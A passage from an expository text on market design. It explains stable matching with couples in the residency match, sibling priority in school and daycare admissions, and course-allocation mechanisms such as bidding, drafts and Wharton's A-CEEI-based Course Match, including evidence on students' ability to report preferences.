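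A larger market can also lack a stable matching. *Matching with Couples Revisited* (Ashlagi, Braverman and Hassidim, 2010) extends the example to a market with any number of one-post hospitals and one more doctor than there are posts. One couple wants two jobs or none, and every hospital ranks one partner above all the single doctors and the other below them. If the couple has two jobs, some single doctor is unemployed and can replace the lower-ranked partner. If the couple has no jobs, one post is empty, so the lower-ranked partner can take it and the other can replace any single doctor.

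### The Roth–Peranson algorithm

The residency match uses an algorithm that Alvin Roth and Elliott Peranson described in 1999. More than 40 clearinghouses have used it. In outline, it works like this:

1. Match the single doctors by deferred acceptance.
2. Add one couple, which applies to pairs of jobs in order of preference until it finds a pair of hospitals that will accept both partners.
3. Let any single doctor who has lost a job apply elsewhere before the next couple enters.
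4. If a hospital and a doctor or couple would now rather match with each other, let them do so, and repeat until there are no such cases.
5. If the same moves keep repeating, break off and continue with other applicants.

The last step is necessary because the algorithm can loop in markets like the one above. Sam starts at City. The couple applies, Maria replaces Sam, and William takes the empty post at County. Sam then applies to County, which drops William for him. Maria no longer wants her job without William and leaves City. City, which had rejected Sam, now wants him back, and the market is where it started. In larger markets, the algorithm sometimes, but not always, finds a stable matching after breaking such a loop. The full rules for breaking loops are not public.

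Eytan Ronn proved in 1990 that deciding whether a market with couples has a stable matching is NP-complete, so no algorithm is likely to solve the problem quickly in every case. Csáji, Manlove and colleagues explain in *Couples can be tractable* (2023) that the problem is NP-complete even if every hospital has one post and there are no single doctors. Later work showed that this remains true if, in addition, no couple ranks more than two pairs and no hospital ranks more than two doctors.

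Finding the least unstable matching can be harder than finding a stable one. Csáji and colleagues show that if each couple applies for only one pair of jobs, as Maria and William do, a computer can quickly find a stable matching or establish that none exists. But if none exists, it is NP-hard to find a matching with the fewest deviations, or even one that comes reasonably close to that number.

Couples also remove two other advantages of deferred acceptance. Every stable matching employs the same doctors when there are no couples, so the choice of stable algorithm can't affect who is left without a job, but with couples, two stable matchings may employ different numbers of doctors. Doctors can also sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences when couples are present, although Kojima and colleagues give conditions under which honesty is approximately the best strategy in a large market.

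### Why failures are rare

Despite these results, the residency match has found a stable matching every year since 1983, sometimes after small adjustments to hospitals' capacities, according to Csáji and colleagues. Kojima and colleagues also found a stable matching in all nine years of the psychology data. On average, only 63 single applicants a year, or 2%, got a less preferred job than they would have without couples in the market.

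Kojima and colleagues explain this record by the size of the markets. They consider a series of ever larger markets with n hospitals and make these assumptions:

- The number of couples grows more slowly than the square root of n.
- The number of single doctors grows no faster than n.
- Doctors' lists stay short, growing at most in proportion to the logarithm of n.
- Doctors choose programs partly at random, and no hospital is more than a fixed number of times as popular as another.
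- Hospitals rank doctors individually and are willing to hire anyone who lists them.

Under these assumptions, the probability that a stable matching exists approaches 1. The proof uses a simple procedure that adds couples one at a time and stops if anyone applies to a hospital where another couple has already applied. If this never happens, the resulting matching is stable. In a large market with short lists, many hospitals still have empty posts, so a doctor who loses a job to a couple will probably find one of these before applying to a hospital where another couple has applied. Real markets have such vacancies too. In the 2026 residency match, 2,862 posts went unfilled, even though there were more applicants than posts.

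The square root appears because any two couples might interfere with each other. Ten times as many couples make about a hundred times as many pairs of couples, so the market needs about a hundred times as many hospitals to keep the risk the same. The theorem concerns only how fast the number of couples grows, so it doesn't give a safe number for any particular market.

Simulations give a better idea of the risk in markets of realistic size. When the number of couples equalled the square root of the number of posts, Kojima and colleagues found a stable matching in at least 96% of simulated markets with 2,000 posts or more. With 600 couples and 26,000 posts, roughly the size of the residency match at the time, they found one about 95% of the time. At that rate the match would fail about once every twenty years, and the real match has done somewhat better.

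The residency match has far more couples than the square-root rule covers, since the square root of 26,000 is only about 160. Ashlagi and colleagues therefore looked for a result that allows more couples. Their algorithm also adds couples one at a time, but if one couple takes a job from another, it starts again with the couple that took the job placed ahead of the couple that lost it. This often avoids the conflict, because the couple that would have lost its job applies later and goes somewhere else. The algorithm fails only if it runs out of new orders to try or if a couple sets off a chain of moves in which one of its own members loses a job, as happened to Maria and William.

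With this method, the number of couples can grow almost as fast as the number of single doctors, provided that couples' share of the market keeps shrinking. The probability of a stable matching still approaches 1, and the chance that any given doctor can gain by lying approaches 0. Ashlagi and colleagues allow doctors to rank every hospital, but they assume that posts outnumber doctors by a fixed proportion.

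If couples remain a constant share of a growing market, the probability of failure doesn't approach zero. Suppose there are 10,000 hospitals with one post each, 2,000 couples and 2,000 single doctors, all with random preferences. The pattern in the example can arise when a single doctor's two favourite hospitals are also a couple's favourite pair. For any given couple and single doctor, the chance of this is about 2 in 100 million, and the hospitals' rankings then fit the pattern a quarter of the time. There are four million ways to combine a couple with a single doctor, so the expected number of such trios is about 0.02. If everything in the market becomes ten times larger, there are a hundred times as many combinations, but each is a hundred times less likely to fit the pattern, so the expected number doesn't change. If everything else grows tenfold but the number of couples stays at 2,000,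 the expected number falls to 0.002. Other applicants can sometimes break up such a trio by taking one of the two posts, but Ashlagi and colleagues prove that when couples are a constant share and there are enough spare posts, the chance of failure stays above a fixed positive level.

The constant-share result may be more relevant to the residency match. Couples made up an average of 4.4% of applicants from 1992 to 2009, and about 5.2% of those who submitted lists in 2026. If so, the match has succeeded because couples are a small share of applicants, and market growth alone wouldn't make it safer. *Near-Feasible Stable Matchings with Couples*, a 2015 draft by Nguyen and Vohra, cites research that puts the share as high as 40% in some other markets. It also cites a study by Péter Biró and colleagues in which the Roth–Peranson algorithm often failed when there were many couples. Hungary has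 a similar problem with trainee high school teachers, almost all of whom need places in two subjects.

### Adding or moving a few posts

A clearinghouse can also change the number of posts slightly so that a stable matching exists. Nguyen and Vohra (2018), in *Near-Feasible Stable Matchings with Couples*, proved that it can always do this without any hospital gaining or losing more than two posts, and with the total number of posts either staying the same or rising by at most four. These limits hold for any market size, number of couples and doctors' preferences, as long as each hospital ranks doctors individually.

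The method first lets doctors divide their time between jobs, as Huang's proof does for firms that want teams. A theorem Herbert Scarf published in 1967 guarantees that a stable arrangement of this kind exists. In the example, the couple works half-time at its chosen pair of hospitals, and Sam works half-time at each. Sam would like more time at City, but City prefers Maria. The couple would also like more time, but County prefers Sam to William.

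The second stage turns part-time jobs into full-time ones. Nobody with a full week's work may lose it, and nobody may get a job that wasn't part of the divided arrangement. In the example, if City adds a second post for Sam, the couple can have both its jobs and all three doctors get their first choice.

The limit of two posts per hospital comes from this second stage. The method stops enforcing a hospital's capacity once its unsettled part-time jobs would make at most three posts if they all became full-time. If three such jobs add up to one post, making them all full-time adds two posts. If they add up to two, cancelling them all removes two. Nguyen and Vohra show in an online appendix that the proof can't be adjusted to give a tighter limit, although a different method might give one.

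Four extra posts would cost little nationally. The 2015 draft, which had looser limits (three posts per hospital and nine in total), puts the average cost of an extra resident at about $100,000, compared with more than $10 billion in total spending on resident training. Losing two posts could still be serious for a small program, since some internal medicine programs had only four, while others had 30. Small programs are often rural, but couples are usually advised to apply in cities, where more hospitals are close together. One version of the method leaves capacities unchanged at rural hospitals where no couple applies.

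The method also deals with the case in which both partners apply to the same hospital. Suppose a hospital with two posts ranks the partners first and third, and two single doctors second and fourth. If it could choose freely among all four, it would hire its first and second choices rather than both partners, so the usual definition treats hiring the two single doctors as stable. But the hospital would probably prefer the couple to the two single doctors, since its first choice is better than its second and its third is better than its fourth. Nguyen and Vohra's matchings satisfy a stricter definition that rules out hiring the two single doctors in this case.

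The method's first stage can be slow. Csáji and colleagues offer a fast alternative that changes each hospital's capacity by at most one, but it restricts couples' preferences. If each partner finds a job acceptable, the couple must accept the two jobs together, and it must be better off when either partner gets a better job. These conditions exclude the couple that wants to be together in Boston or Los Angeles. The alternative could suit partners looking for different kinds of work in the same city.

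Changing capacities also works only if hospitals accept the changes. In the example, the clearinghouse could close County's post and open a second one at City. Sam would work at City, and the matching would be stable for the new capacities. But if County could still pay for a doctor, it could hire William while Maria took the second post at City. In *Near-Feasible Stable Matchings*, Glitzner (2026) studies this problem in markets where people from a single pool can each have several partners, such as researchers looking for collaborators. Simple algorithms can minimise both the largest change to anyone's capacity and the total change at once, and few changes were usually enough in simulated markets. However, if the clearinghouse can't increase anyone's capacity, it is NP-hard to find the matching that gives people the least reason to deviate.

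Small capacity changes can also help with other complementarities. *Near-Feasible Solutions to Complex Stable Matching Problems* (Csáji, 2025) proves that such changes can always restore stability in several other hard matching problems, including one where groups of people match together and one where several colleges share a quota.

### Siblings who apply in the same year

Schools can favour a child whose older sibling already attends by giving the child a higher priority, and deferred acceptance still works as usual. In Chile's national admission system, 15% of the 124,492 high school applicants in the 2024–2025 cycle had sibling priority at one or more of the programs they ranked, according to *Rules, Choice, and Chance* (2026).

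Siblings who apply in the same year are harder to keep together because neither has a place yet. *Overlapping Reserves without a Common Priority* (2026) describes how Chilean families can choose a joint application, which moves a school to the top of the younger children's lists when an older child gets a place there. The same study reconstructed the official procedure and reproduced all 3,795,168 results from 2017 to 2025.

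This rule is much simpler than a ranking of pairs. The younger child's result doesn't affect the older child's, so siblings can't cause the kind of loop that Maria and William did. But the rule can give families an outcome they don't want. Suppose Sofía and her younger brother Diego both prefer North school to South school, but their parents would rather have both children at South than one at each. Sofía gets a place at North. North is already at the top of Diego's list, but children with higher priority fill his grade there, so he goes to South.

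If South also has room for Sofía, this outcome isn't stable under the family's real preferences, because the parents would rather move her there and South would admit her. The parents could have avoided the problem by falsely listing South first for Sofía. Chile's rule therefore keeps the form simple and ensures that the procedure always finishes, but the outcome can be unstable and parents can benefit from misreporting their preferences. A list of pairs would let the parents state what they want, but it could bring back the problems that arise with couples.

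A district could instead guarantee siblings the same school, but this can conflict with other children's priorities. Suppose a school has one place in each of two grades. An older sister has the highest priority in her grade, but her brother ranks below an only child in his. If the school admits both siblings, it passes over the only child for the lower-priority brother. If it refuses both, the sister loses a place her priority entitled her to. Umut Dur, Thayer Morrill and William Phan argue in *Family Ties* (2022) that the usual ban on passing over higher-priority children is therefore unsuitable when siblings must stay together. They propose a standard that takes siblings into account, and strategy-proof mechanisms that meet it.

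*Daycare Matching with Siblings* (2026) studies the Japanese city of Koriyama, where many parents feel as strongly as Maria and William and would rather have no daycare places than places at two different centres. Siblings who applied at the same time had no special priority, which made it harder for them to get places together. The city used the researchers' simulations to choose new priority points that would make this easier. Extra points for siblings can make it harder for families with one child to get a place.

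The study also shows how siblings can distort estimates of what parents want. Suppose a family turns down places at separate schools one kilometre from home for two places at the same school three kilometres away. A standard model, which treats each child's choice separately, would underestimate how much the family dislikes distance, and therefore how much it would gain from two places at the same school close to home.

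## Assigning course schedules with artificial money

Unlike a couple's two jobs, a student's courses all go to one person, who can compare whole schedules directly. Courses also have no preferences over students, so universities can aim for efficiency and fairness instead of stability. The difficulty is the number of possible schedules, which is almost 20 billion for a choice of five courses from 300, ignoring timetable clashes. Universities also can't use real money to assign seats. *The Combinatorial Assignment Problem* (Budish, 2008) cites cases in which administrators punished students for trading seats for cash.

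Many universities have therefore asked students to bid on or rank courses individually. Both methods can give a student one course without another when the student wants them only together.

### Bidding points on single courses

*Course Bidding at Business Schools* (Sönmez and Ünver, 2010) analyses a procedure in which each student divides a fixed number of points among courses. A computer processes the bids from highest to lowest, and a bid succeeds if the course still has a seat and the student's schedule still has room. The University of Michigan's business school used almost exactly this procedure, and Columbia, Berkeley, Northwestern, Yale and Princeton used variants.

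Suppose Nadia has 1,000 points and wants a laboratory course and the lectures that go with it, but has no use for either alone. She bids 500 on each. If the last laboratory seat goes for 400 points and the last lecture seat for 600, she gets the laboratory without the lectures. She had enough points for both, but had to guess how to divide them. This is the exposure problem that airline 1 faced when the airport sold its slots one at a time.

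The procedure can also fail students with additive values. In an example from Budish, Alice values four courses at 700, 200, 50 and 50, and bids those amounts. The seats go for 900, 250, 100 and 75, so she gets none, although her 1,000 points were enough for the first and third. The procedure treats her unspent points as if they were money she could keep.

Bids also reflect how much competition a student expects. Sönmez and Ünver describe a student who can take five of six courses and values one at 150 and the others at 100 each. Expecting the favourite to have empty seats, the student bids 1 point on it and 200 on each of the others. If each of the larger bids has a 70% chance of success, there is a 17% chance that all five succeed. If they do, the schedule is full before the computer reaches the 1-point bid, and the student misses the favourite course even though it has room.

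Sönmez and Ünver propose that students rank courses as well as bid on them. Deferred acceptance then uses the rankings to decide where each student applies and the bids to decide whom each course accepts. Krishna and Ünver (2005) compared this method with ordinary bidding in a field experiment at Michigan in spring 2004, and *Improving the Efficiency of Course Bidding at Business Schools* added a laboratory study. The laboratory participants earned a separate amount for each course, so that study couldn't show how either method handles courses that students value more in combination.

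A ranking of single courses is enough if preferences are *responsive*, meaning that a student who prefers one course to another does so whatever else is in the schedule. This is weaker than additivity because it concerns only which course the student prefers, not by how much. Sönmez and Ünver's method can also handle timetable clashes and other preferences that satisfy the substitutes condition, but not Nadia's. They prove that, with enough courses and bidding points, there may be no market outcome if one student's preferences violate the condition. In such cases, they suggest letting students bid on whole schedules, as the University of Chicago's business school did.

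### Taking turns

Harvard Business School used a draft, like those in professional sports, to allocate about 9,000 course seats a year to some 900 students. Each student ranked individual courses, and a computer picked one course per student in each round. The order was random in the first round and reversed in each later round. Budish and Cantillon (2010) studied this system in *The Multi-unit Assignment Problem*.

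If Nadia picks tenth in the first round, she picks 891st in the second. She may get a laboratory seat and then wait through 1,780 other picks, by which time the lectures may be full. She can drop the laboratory course afterwards, but can replace it only with a course that still has room.

The draft also gives students a reason to lie about their preferences. A student who truthfully ranks an unpopular course first wastes an early pick on a seat that would still be available later. Budish and Cantillon could measure the harm from this misreporting because they had students' submitted rankings and a survey of their true preferences. The table shows their results for the draft and for a random serial dictatorship, in which each student in turn takes a full schedule.

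| | Students who get their favourite course | Average rank of the ten courses received |
|---|---|---|
| Draft, if everyone were honest | 83% | 7.76 |
| Draft, as students actually played it | 60% | 8.35 |
| Random serial dictatorship | 47% | 8.94 |

The best possible average rank is 5.5. Serial dictatorship did worst here, although it is strategy-proof and would let Nadia choose both her courses at once. Students at the front of the line took their eighth or ninth choices even when these were someone else's first choice. Every alternative has a similar problem, because earlier theorems show that essentially the only strategy-proof and Pareto-efficient procedures for this problem are dictatorships. The published version, Budish and Cantillon (2012), therefore designs a new draft that reduces the harm from strategic behaviour without eliminating it.

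### Buying a whole schedule

Budish (2011), in the published version of *The Combinatorial Assignment Problem*, proposed *approximate competitive equilibrium from equal incomes*, or A-CEEI. It works like this:

1. Students report their preferences over whole schedules.
2. Each student gets a budget of artificial money. The budgets are almost equal, with small random differences.
3. A computer looks for course prices at which the number of students who want each course roughly matches the number of seats.
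4. Each student gets the schedule they like best among those they can afford.

Students don't bid, so Nadia doesn't have to divide her points in advance. If the laboratory costs 400 and the lectures cost 600, a budget of 1,000 buys both. If the lectures cost 700, she can't afford both and gets the best alternative she can afford. She never gets the laboratory alone, as long as she has reported that she doesn't want it without the lectures. The procedure works without assumptions about which courses are complements or substitutes.

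The budgets can't be exactly equal because suitable prices may not exist then. Segal-Halevi, in *Competitive Equilibrium For almost All Incomes*, notes that this can happen with just two people and one object. If both have 100 points and want the same seat, both can afford it at any price up to 100 and neither can at a higher price. If one has 101 points instead, only that person can afford the seat at a price of 100.5.

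A small difference in budgets is better than a large one because it limits how much one student can take. In Budish's example, two people each want two of four objects: a big diamond, a small diamond, a pretty rock and an ugly rock. With budgets of 101 and 100, the following prices clear the market.

| | Price |
|---|---|
| Big diamond | 101 |
| Small diamond | 90 |
| Pretty rock | 10 |
| Ugly rock | 0 |

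The richer person buys the big diamond and takes the ugly rock for free. The other buys the small diamond and the pretty rock. Under serial dictatorship, whoever went first would take both diamonds.

### When no prices clear the market exactly

Unequal budgets don't solve every problem that complementarities cause. Suppose three courses have one seat each, and three students have budgets of 100, 101 and 102. The first wants courses A and B, the second wants B and C, and the third wants C and A. None of them values a single course on its own. Their preferences follow the same pattern as those of Huang's three firms.

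Any two of these pairs share a course, so only one student can get a pair. If the first student gets A and B, nobody takes C, so C must be free in an exact equilibrium. B must then cost more than 101 to keep the second student from buying B and C, and A must cost more than 102 to keep the third from buying A and C. Together, A and B would cost more than 203, but the first student has a budget of 100. The same argument rules out the other two pairs.

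An approximate equilibrium does exist. If each course costs 50.4, a pair costs 100.8, so the second and third students buy their pairs and the first can't. A and B each fill their one seat, but C has two students, which the school could solve by adding a seat to C.

Budish proved that there are always prices at which the total error is no more than √(kM/2), where k is the largest number of courses a student can take and M is the number of courses on offer. The total error is the square root of the sum of the squares of the number of students too many or too few in each course. Empty seats in a free course don't count. In the example, k is 2 and M is 3, so the bound is about 1.7, and the actual error is 1.

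For a business school with 300 courses and schedules of up to eight, the bound is about 35. This would allow an error of two seats in every course, or five seats in each of 48 courses. Budish calculated a bound of 11 for one semester at Harvard, when the school was allocating about 4,500 seats. The bound doesn't grow with the number of students or the size of classes, so the error becomes a smaller share of all seats as a school grows. But an extra student can still be a serious problem if the room is full.

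### Fairness and honesty, approximately

Under A-CEEI, a student may envy another's schedule, but there is always a single course whose removal from that schedule would end the envy.

When budgets are nearly equal, a student who envies another's schedule would stop envying it if a particular course were removed. Suppose Leo has 100 points and envies Mia, whose five courses cost at most 101. Removing each course in turn gives five shorter schedules, which together cost four times as much as the full one, or at most 404. At least one of them costs no more than 81. Leo could have bought that schedule but chose something else, so he likes his own at least as much.

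The guarantee is weaker when courses are complements. Suppose Nadia and another student both want the laboratory and the lectures, but only together, and each course has one seat left. Giving both seats to one student and nothing to the other still satisfies the guarantee. The student left out would not envy the other's schedule if the laboratory were removed from it, because the lectures are useless without the laboratory.

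Reporting preferences truthfully is also only approximately optimal for students. Students can't influence their random budgets, and in a large school one student's report hardly changes the prices. Each student gets the best affordable schedule according to their own report, so a false report would usually lead to a worse schedule. Budish calls this property *strategyproof in the large*. In a small school, a student might still gain by misreporting to change the prices.

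Using the Harvard data, Budish found that A-CEEI would give students better results than the draft as they actually played it, though slightly worse results than a draft in which everyone was honest. The error in matching students to seats was well below the bound. The data contained rankings of individual courses, so this comparison didn't measure the advantage of keeping complementary courses together.

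Budish proved that suitable prices always exist, unlike stable matchings with couples, but his proof doesn't give a practical way to find them. Abraham Othman, Christos Papadimitriou and Aviad Rubinstein later showed that finding them is *PPAD-complete*. PPAD is a class of search problems that a computer can solve by following a path one step at a time, but the path may be extremely long and nobody knows a general shortcut. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a game is another problem in this class. "Complete" means that a fast method for this problem would provide fast methods for all the others, and most computer scientists think no such method exists.

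### Course Match at Wharton

The Wharton School at the University of Pennsylvania nevertheless replaced its course auction with a version of A-CEEI in autumn 2013. *Course Match* (Budish, Cachon and colleagues, 2017) describes the system, which served about 1,700 students and up to 350 courses a semester. Students gave each course a value and could raise or lower the value of any pair. Second-year students had a budget of 5,000 points plus a random extra of up to about 80, and first-year students had less.

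The computation had three stages:

1. **Search for prices.** The computer starts with random prices and works out which schedule each student would buy. It then tries many small changes, such as raising the prices of overfull courses, and moves to the best new set of prices even if it is worse than the last. After five moves without an improvement, it starts again from new random prices.
2. **Remove excess students.** The computer takes the most overfull course and raises its price until the excess falls by half. It repeats this until every course is within its maximum capacity.
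3. **Fill empty seats.** Students take turns with a budget 10% larger than before, which they can use only to keep their own courses or add ones with room. Second-year students go first, and within each year those with the smallest random extras go first.

The first stage takes by far the most computation. Finding one student's best affordable schedule is a small optimisation problem. A run with 1,700 students and 500 searches, each with 100 steps and about 50 price changes to test per step, requires solving about 4.25 billion of these problems. At a thousandth of a second each, they would take one processor seven weeks. Wharton used seven servers, each with 32 processor cores, for 48 hours. The spring 2014 run solved 4.5 billion of these problems and tested two million sets of prices. In more than 95% of the searches, the computer had to pass through worse prices before reaching the best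 ones it found.

Complementary courses also slowed the second stage. When the researchers tried removing one excess student at a time, the prices of courses that students wanted together crept up in turn. Removing all of a course's excess students at once was faster but left too many empty seats, so they chose to remove half.

Each server produced its own solution, and the table shows the one the school initially chose for spring 2014. The last column gives the value of the empty seats in courses with a positive price, as a share of the value of all seats.

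| After stage | Seats over or under capacity | Value of empty seats |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Search for prices | 42 | 0.54% |
| 2. Remove excess students | 86 | 1.13% |
| 3. Fill empty seats | 13 | 0.02% |

Late changes to the courses forced the school to run the system again with less computing time, and the final loss was 0.07%. In autumn 2013, the loss was 0.19%. The squared error after the first stage was 103, far below the theoretical limit of 1,404.

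The most sought-after seats were also spread more evenly under Course Match than under the auction. In autumn 2012, under the auction, 32% of second-year students got no seat in any of the 20 most expensive courses, and 5% got three or more. A year later, under Course Match, 13% got none and nobody got three or more. This isn't a controlled comparison, because the two systems set prices differently and served different students, but Course Match's almost equal budgets should spread seats more evenly.

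The third stage weakens the original guarantees. A student with an early turn may add an excellent course that a classmate with the same budget never had a chance to buy. But fewer than 15% of students spent more than their original budgets.

### A faster way to find prices

In *Practical algorithms and experimentally validated incentives for equilibrium-based fair division (A-CEEI)*, Budish, Gao and colleagues (2023) describe an algorithm that makes the second and third stages unnecessary. A variant of it is now in use through Cognomos, the company that supplies A-CEEI to universities. Instead of adjusting only prices, it also makes small changes to budgets:

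1. Set every price to zero.
2. Work out which schedules each student would choose if their budget were slightly larger or smaller.
3. Choose the combination of budgets, within these narrow ranges, that brings the number of students in each course closest to its capacity.
4. If the match isn't exact, raise the prices of overfull courses, lower those of courses with empty seats, and go back to step 2.

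Suppose one seat costs 100.5 points, and two students with 101 and 102 points both want it. Reducing the first student's budget to 100 leaves one buyer without changing any price. When prices are already nearly right, small budget changes like this can often resolve the remaining excess demand. In the experiments, all budgets stayed within about 4% of one another.

In one test on real course data, the new algorithm found an exact solution in under a minute, while the previous commercial algorithm had not found one after four hours. Even the largest problem, with several thousand students and around a thousand classes, took less than an hour on a laptop. The algorithm matched students to seats exactly in every case the researchers tried. It can't always do so, because no small change in budgets would produce an exact match for the three students who want overlapping pairs.

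These tests used a restricted kind of preference, in which a schedule's value was the sum of its course values, plus a large bonus if it met the student's minimum number of units. The algorithm excluded schedules with clashes. The bonus is a complementarity, since a course is worth much more when it completes the required units. But the formula gave no extra value to particular pairs of courses like Nadia's. The results therefore don't show that exact solutions would be as common at a school where many students want specific courses together.

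### Can students cheat the new algorithm?

Choosing budgets after seeing students' reports creates a new opportunity to cheat. To limit it, the researchers first added a rule that no student may envy anyone whose initial random budget was lower. They then found a way around this rule in their tests.

Suppose Omar and Bea both want the last seat in a computing course. Omar likes a research project even more, and it is free and open to everyone. Bea's second choice is an economics course that is cheap but already full. If Bea doesn't get the computing seat, she will buy economics and overfill it. The algorithm can avoid this by giving her a larger budget than Omar's, so that she buys the computing seat. Omar gets his research project and doesn't envy her, so the rule allows her larger budget even if his initial budget was higher.

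If Omar falsely ranks computing above research, he appears to envy Bea, which the rule forbids whenever his initial budget was higher than hers. The lie improves his chance of getting the computing seat, and he can still take the research project for free. The researchers closed this loophole by comparing Omar's schedule with Bea's courses plus any free courses he could add. He would prefer computing and research together to research alone, so he now counts as envious even when he is honest.

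To see how often lying would benefit a student, Budish and colleagues simulated students who knew their classmates' reports but not the random budgets. Each student tried raising or lowering the reported values of single courses, and the researchers retested every promising lie at least 100 times. The table shows how many beneficial lies they found at three business schools.

| School | No envy rule | Original rule | Stricter rule | Harvard draft |
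|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 150 students | 1 | 0 | 1 | 66 |
| About 500 students, Ivy League | 21 | 15 | 1 | 107 |
| About 500 students, other | 0 | 0 | 0 | 87 |

At the Ivy League school, the profitable lies raised the value students got by an average of 13.5% without an envy rule and 8.5% with the original rule. Only one lie was still profitable under the stricter rule, and it gained 0.02%. Under the Harvard draft, the average gain was 23.5%.

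This is more useful evidence than the theorem about large markets, which requires far more students than there are possible rankings of schedules. No real school could have that many. But the search covered only simple lies, so more complicated ones may work. Manipulation may also be easier in very small markets. The researchers cite a 2015 study by Mason Wright and Yevgeniy Vorobeychik in which 17 students ranked one another as teammates, and a version of A-CEEI was much easier to manipulate than a draft.

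### Lotteries over schedules

In 2016, Thành Nguyen, Ahmad Peivandi and Rakesh Vohra proposed giving students probabilities of getting schedules. Their method first finds an efficient and envy-free division of these probabilities, then turns them into a lottery over actual assignments. If each student wants at most k courses, no course ever exceeds its capacity by more than k − 1 seats.

The three students who want overlapping pairs could each get a 50% chance of their pair. Each course would then have one student on average. The lottery could choose one student half the time and two the other half, with everyone equally likely to be chosen. Whenever it chose two, the course they shared would need one extra seat, which is the limit when k is 2.

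With schedules of up to eight courses, the lottery method allows at most seven extra students in any one course, but it could in principle overfill many courses by seven. Budish's bound would allow 34 extra students in one course if every other course had no error, but it also limits the total error. The lottery is envy-free before the draw, but afterwards an unlucky student may envy a classmate by more than one course. A-CEEI limits envy between the final schedules.

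*Dynamic Combinatorial Assignment* combines random assignment with artificial money for markets that allocate objects repeatedly. The paper constructs random budgets so that, on average, the number of people who get each object equals its supply, whereas the errors from running ordinary A-CEEI each time would build up quickly.

So far, A-CEEI has had more success in practice. Several business schools have recently adopted it in place of bidding, according to *Undergraduate Course Allocation* (2024).

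## Can students report what a combination of courses is worth?

A-CEEI gives each student the best affordable schedule, judged only by the preferences the student has reported. Nobody can rank billions of schedules, so a school has to offer a *reporting language*, a form where students state a limited number of preferences and a computer works out the rest from them. The form has to let Nadia, for example, report that she wants her laboratory course only if she also gets the lectures.

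### Values for courses and pairs

In Course Match, Wharton's version of A-CEEI, a student gives each course a value from 0 to 100 and can add or subtract up to 200 points for any pair. A schedule is worth the sum of its course values plus any adjustments for the pairs in it. The formula is like the one with interaction terms for salary and commute, with courses in place of features. In an example from Wharton's *Course Match Manual* (2014), a student values course A at 100, course B at 60, and the two together at 200. The student adds the extra 40 points because the topics are complementary or the classes meet one after the other.

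Suppose a student wants to take four courses and reports values of 80 for entrepreneurship, 50 for venture capital, 75 and 70 for two similar accounting courses, and 60 for marketing. She adds 40 for taking entrepreneurship with venture capital and subtracts 70 for taking both accounting courses.

| Schedule | Sum of course values | Adjustment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entrepreneurship, venture capital, first accounting course, marketing | 265 | +40 | 305 |
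| Entrepreneurship, both accounting courses, marketing | 285 | −70 | 215 |

Without adjustments, the computer would rank the second schedule first. The deduction of 70 means the second accounting course adds nothing once she has the first. If she disliked the overlap more, she could subtract 145, and the two courses together would be worth nothing.

Nadia can value the laboratory and the lectures at close to zero and add 200 for the pair. That only equals two other courses at 100 each, so if she wants this pair above all else, she has to give her other courses lower values. According to Budish and colleagues, Wharton capped the adjustments because some students in early tests didn't realise that only relative values matter and thought they could use adjustments to get around the limit of 100 per course. Values are also scaled by credits. A half-credit course valued at 100 counts as 50, so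 two of them can't outweigh one full-credit course valued at 100.

### What pairs leave out

Some preferences involve the whole schedule. Suppose a student takes four courses, each meeting either on Mondays and Wednesdays or on Tuesdays and Thursdays. She wants at least one class on each of the four days, but otherwise doesn't care how her courses are spread. She could try to report this by subtracting 10 points for every pair of courses that meet on the same days.

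| Courses on Monday/Wednesday and Tuesday/Thursday | Pairs on the same days | Deduction |
|---|---|---|
| Two and two | 2 | 20 |
| Three and one | 3 | 30 |
| Four and none | 6 | 60 |

This correctly puts the unbalanced week last, but it also puts three and one below two and two, though she likes the two equally. If the courses in the three-and-one schedule were worth 5 points more in total, the computer would choose the wrong schedule.

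Other adjustments can't solve the problem, because under any pair formula the average value of a four-course schedule is a quadratic function of the number of Monday courses it includes. A quadratic that has the same value at one, two and three is constant, so it can't be lower at zero or four.

Students need many pairwise adjustments to express some other preferences. *Paired Course and Dorm Allocation* (2025) counts at least seven introductory probability courses at Stanford, many of which can replace one another. A student who wanted only one of the seven would have to enter 21 negative adjustments, one for each pair.

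Adjustments for sets of any size would let students report every possible ranking of schedules, but Wharton decided that the benefit wasn't worth the added complexity. With 350 courses, there are 61,075 pairs and about seven million sets of three.

### An experiment with real preferences

Before Wharton adopted A-CEEI, Budish and Kessler (2016), in *Can Market Participants Report their Preferences Accurately (Enough)?*, tested whether students could use a simple version of this language. Most matching experiments give participants artificial preferences and pay them according to how well they do. That would have been little use here, because students would only have been repeating preferences the researchers had given them. Budish and Kessler instead used students' own preferences for real courses and checked their reports against direct choices between two schedules.

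In late 2011, 132 Wharton MBA students took part in eight sessions. Each session offered 25 courses from the coming semester, with three to five seats in each, and students tried to build a schedule of five. They did this twice:

- In the auction, they bid artificial points in a first round and could buy and sell seats in three more. They already knew this system from choosing their real courses.
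- For A-CEEI, they had ten minutes to enter course values and pair adjustments. A tool showed the ten schedules that ranked highest according to their entries, so they could spot mistakes.

Half the sessions began with the auction and half with A-CEEI. Each student then compared up to 19 pairs of schedules. The first and last comparisons were both between the student's own two schedules, with the order reversed. In up to 12 others, the student said whether they would rather have a classmate's schedule. The rest used schedules the student would have received under A-CEEI with a larger or smaller budget.

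| Number of students | By direct comparison | By their own reports |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred their A-CEEI schedule | 56 | 79 |
| Preferred their auction schedule | 42 | 35 |
| Got the same schedule from both | 17 | 17 |
| Had no clear preference | 17 | 1 |
| Envied fewer classmates under A-CEEI | 40 | 35 |
| Envied fewer classmates under the auction | 23 | 4 |

Students preferred A-CEEI by 56 to 42, but this is weak evidence, with a one-sided p-value of 0.094. The results by session are somewhat stronger evidence. More students preferred A-CEEI in six of the eight sessions, and the other two were ties.

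The much better result of 79 to 35 suggests that reporting mistakes removed a good part of A-CEEI's advantage, but the real loss is probably smaller. A-CEEI chose each schedule because it scored well on the student's report, so it would tend to win on that measure even if the reports were full of errors. Budish and Kessler treat these figures as an upper limit on what better reporting could achieve.

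The stakes were low, since nobody's real schedule depended on the results and the only payment was two $250 prizes per session, awarded at random. Careless answers would probably have hurt A-CEEI more than the familiar auction. Budish has since become a founding director and shareholder of Cognomos, which supplies A-CEEI.

### Where the reports went wrong

The students' reports contradicted 15.6% of their 1,661 direct comparisons, and about three-quarters of students contradicted themselves at least once. The typical contradiction was 38 points, roughly a third of the value of a favourite course, and only 2.4% of all comparisons were contradicted by more than 100 points. When students said they strongly preferred one schedule, their reports contradicted that preference only 7.9% of the time.

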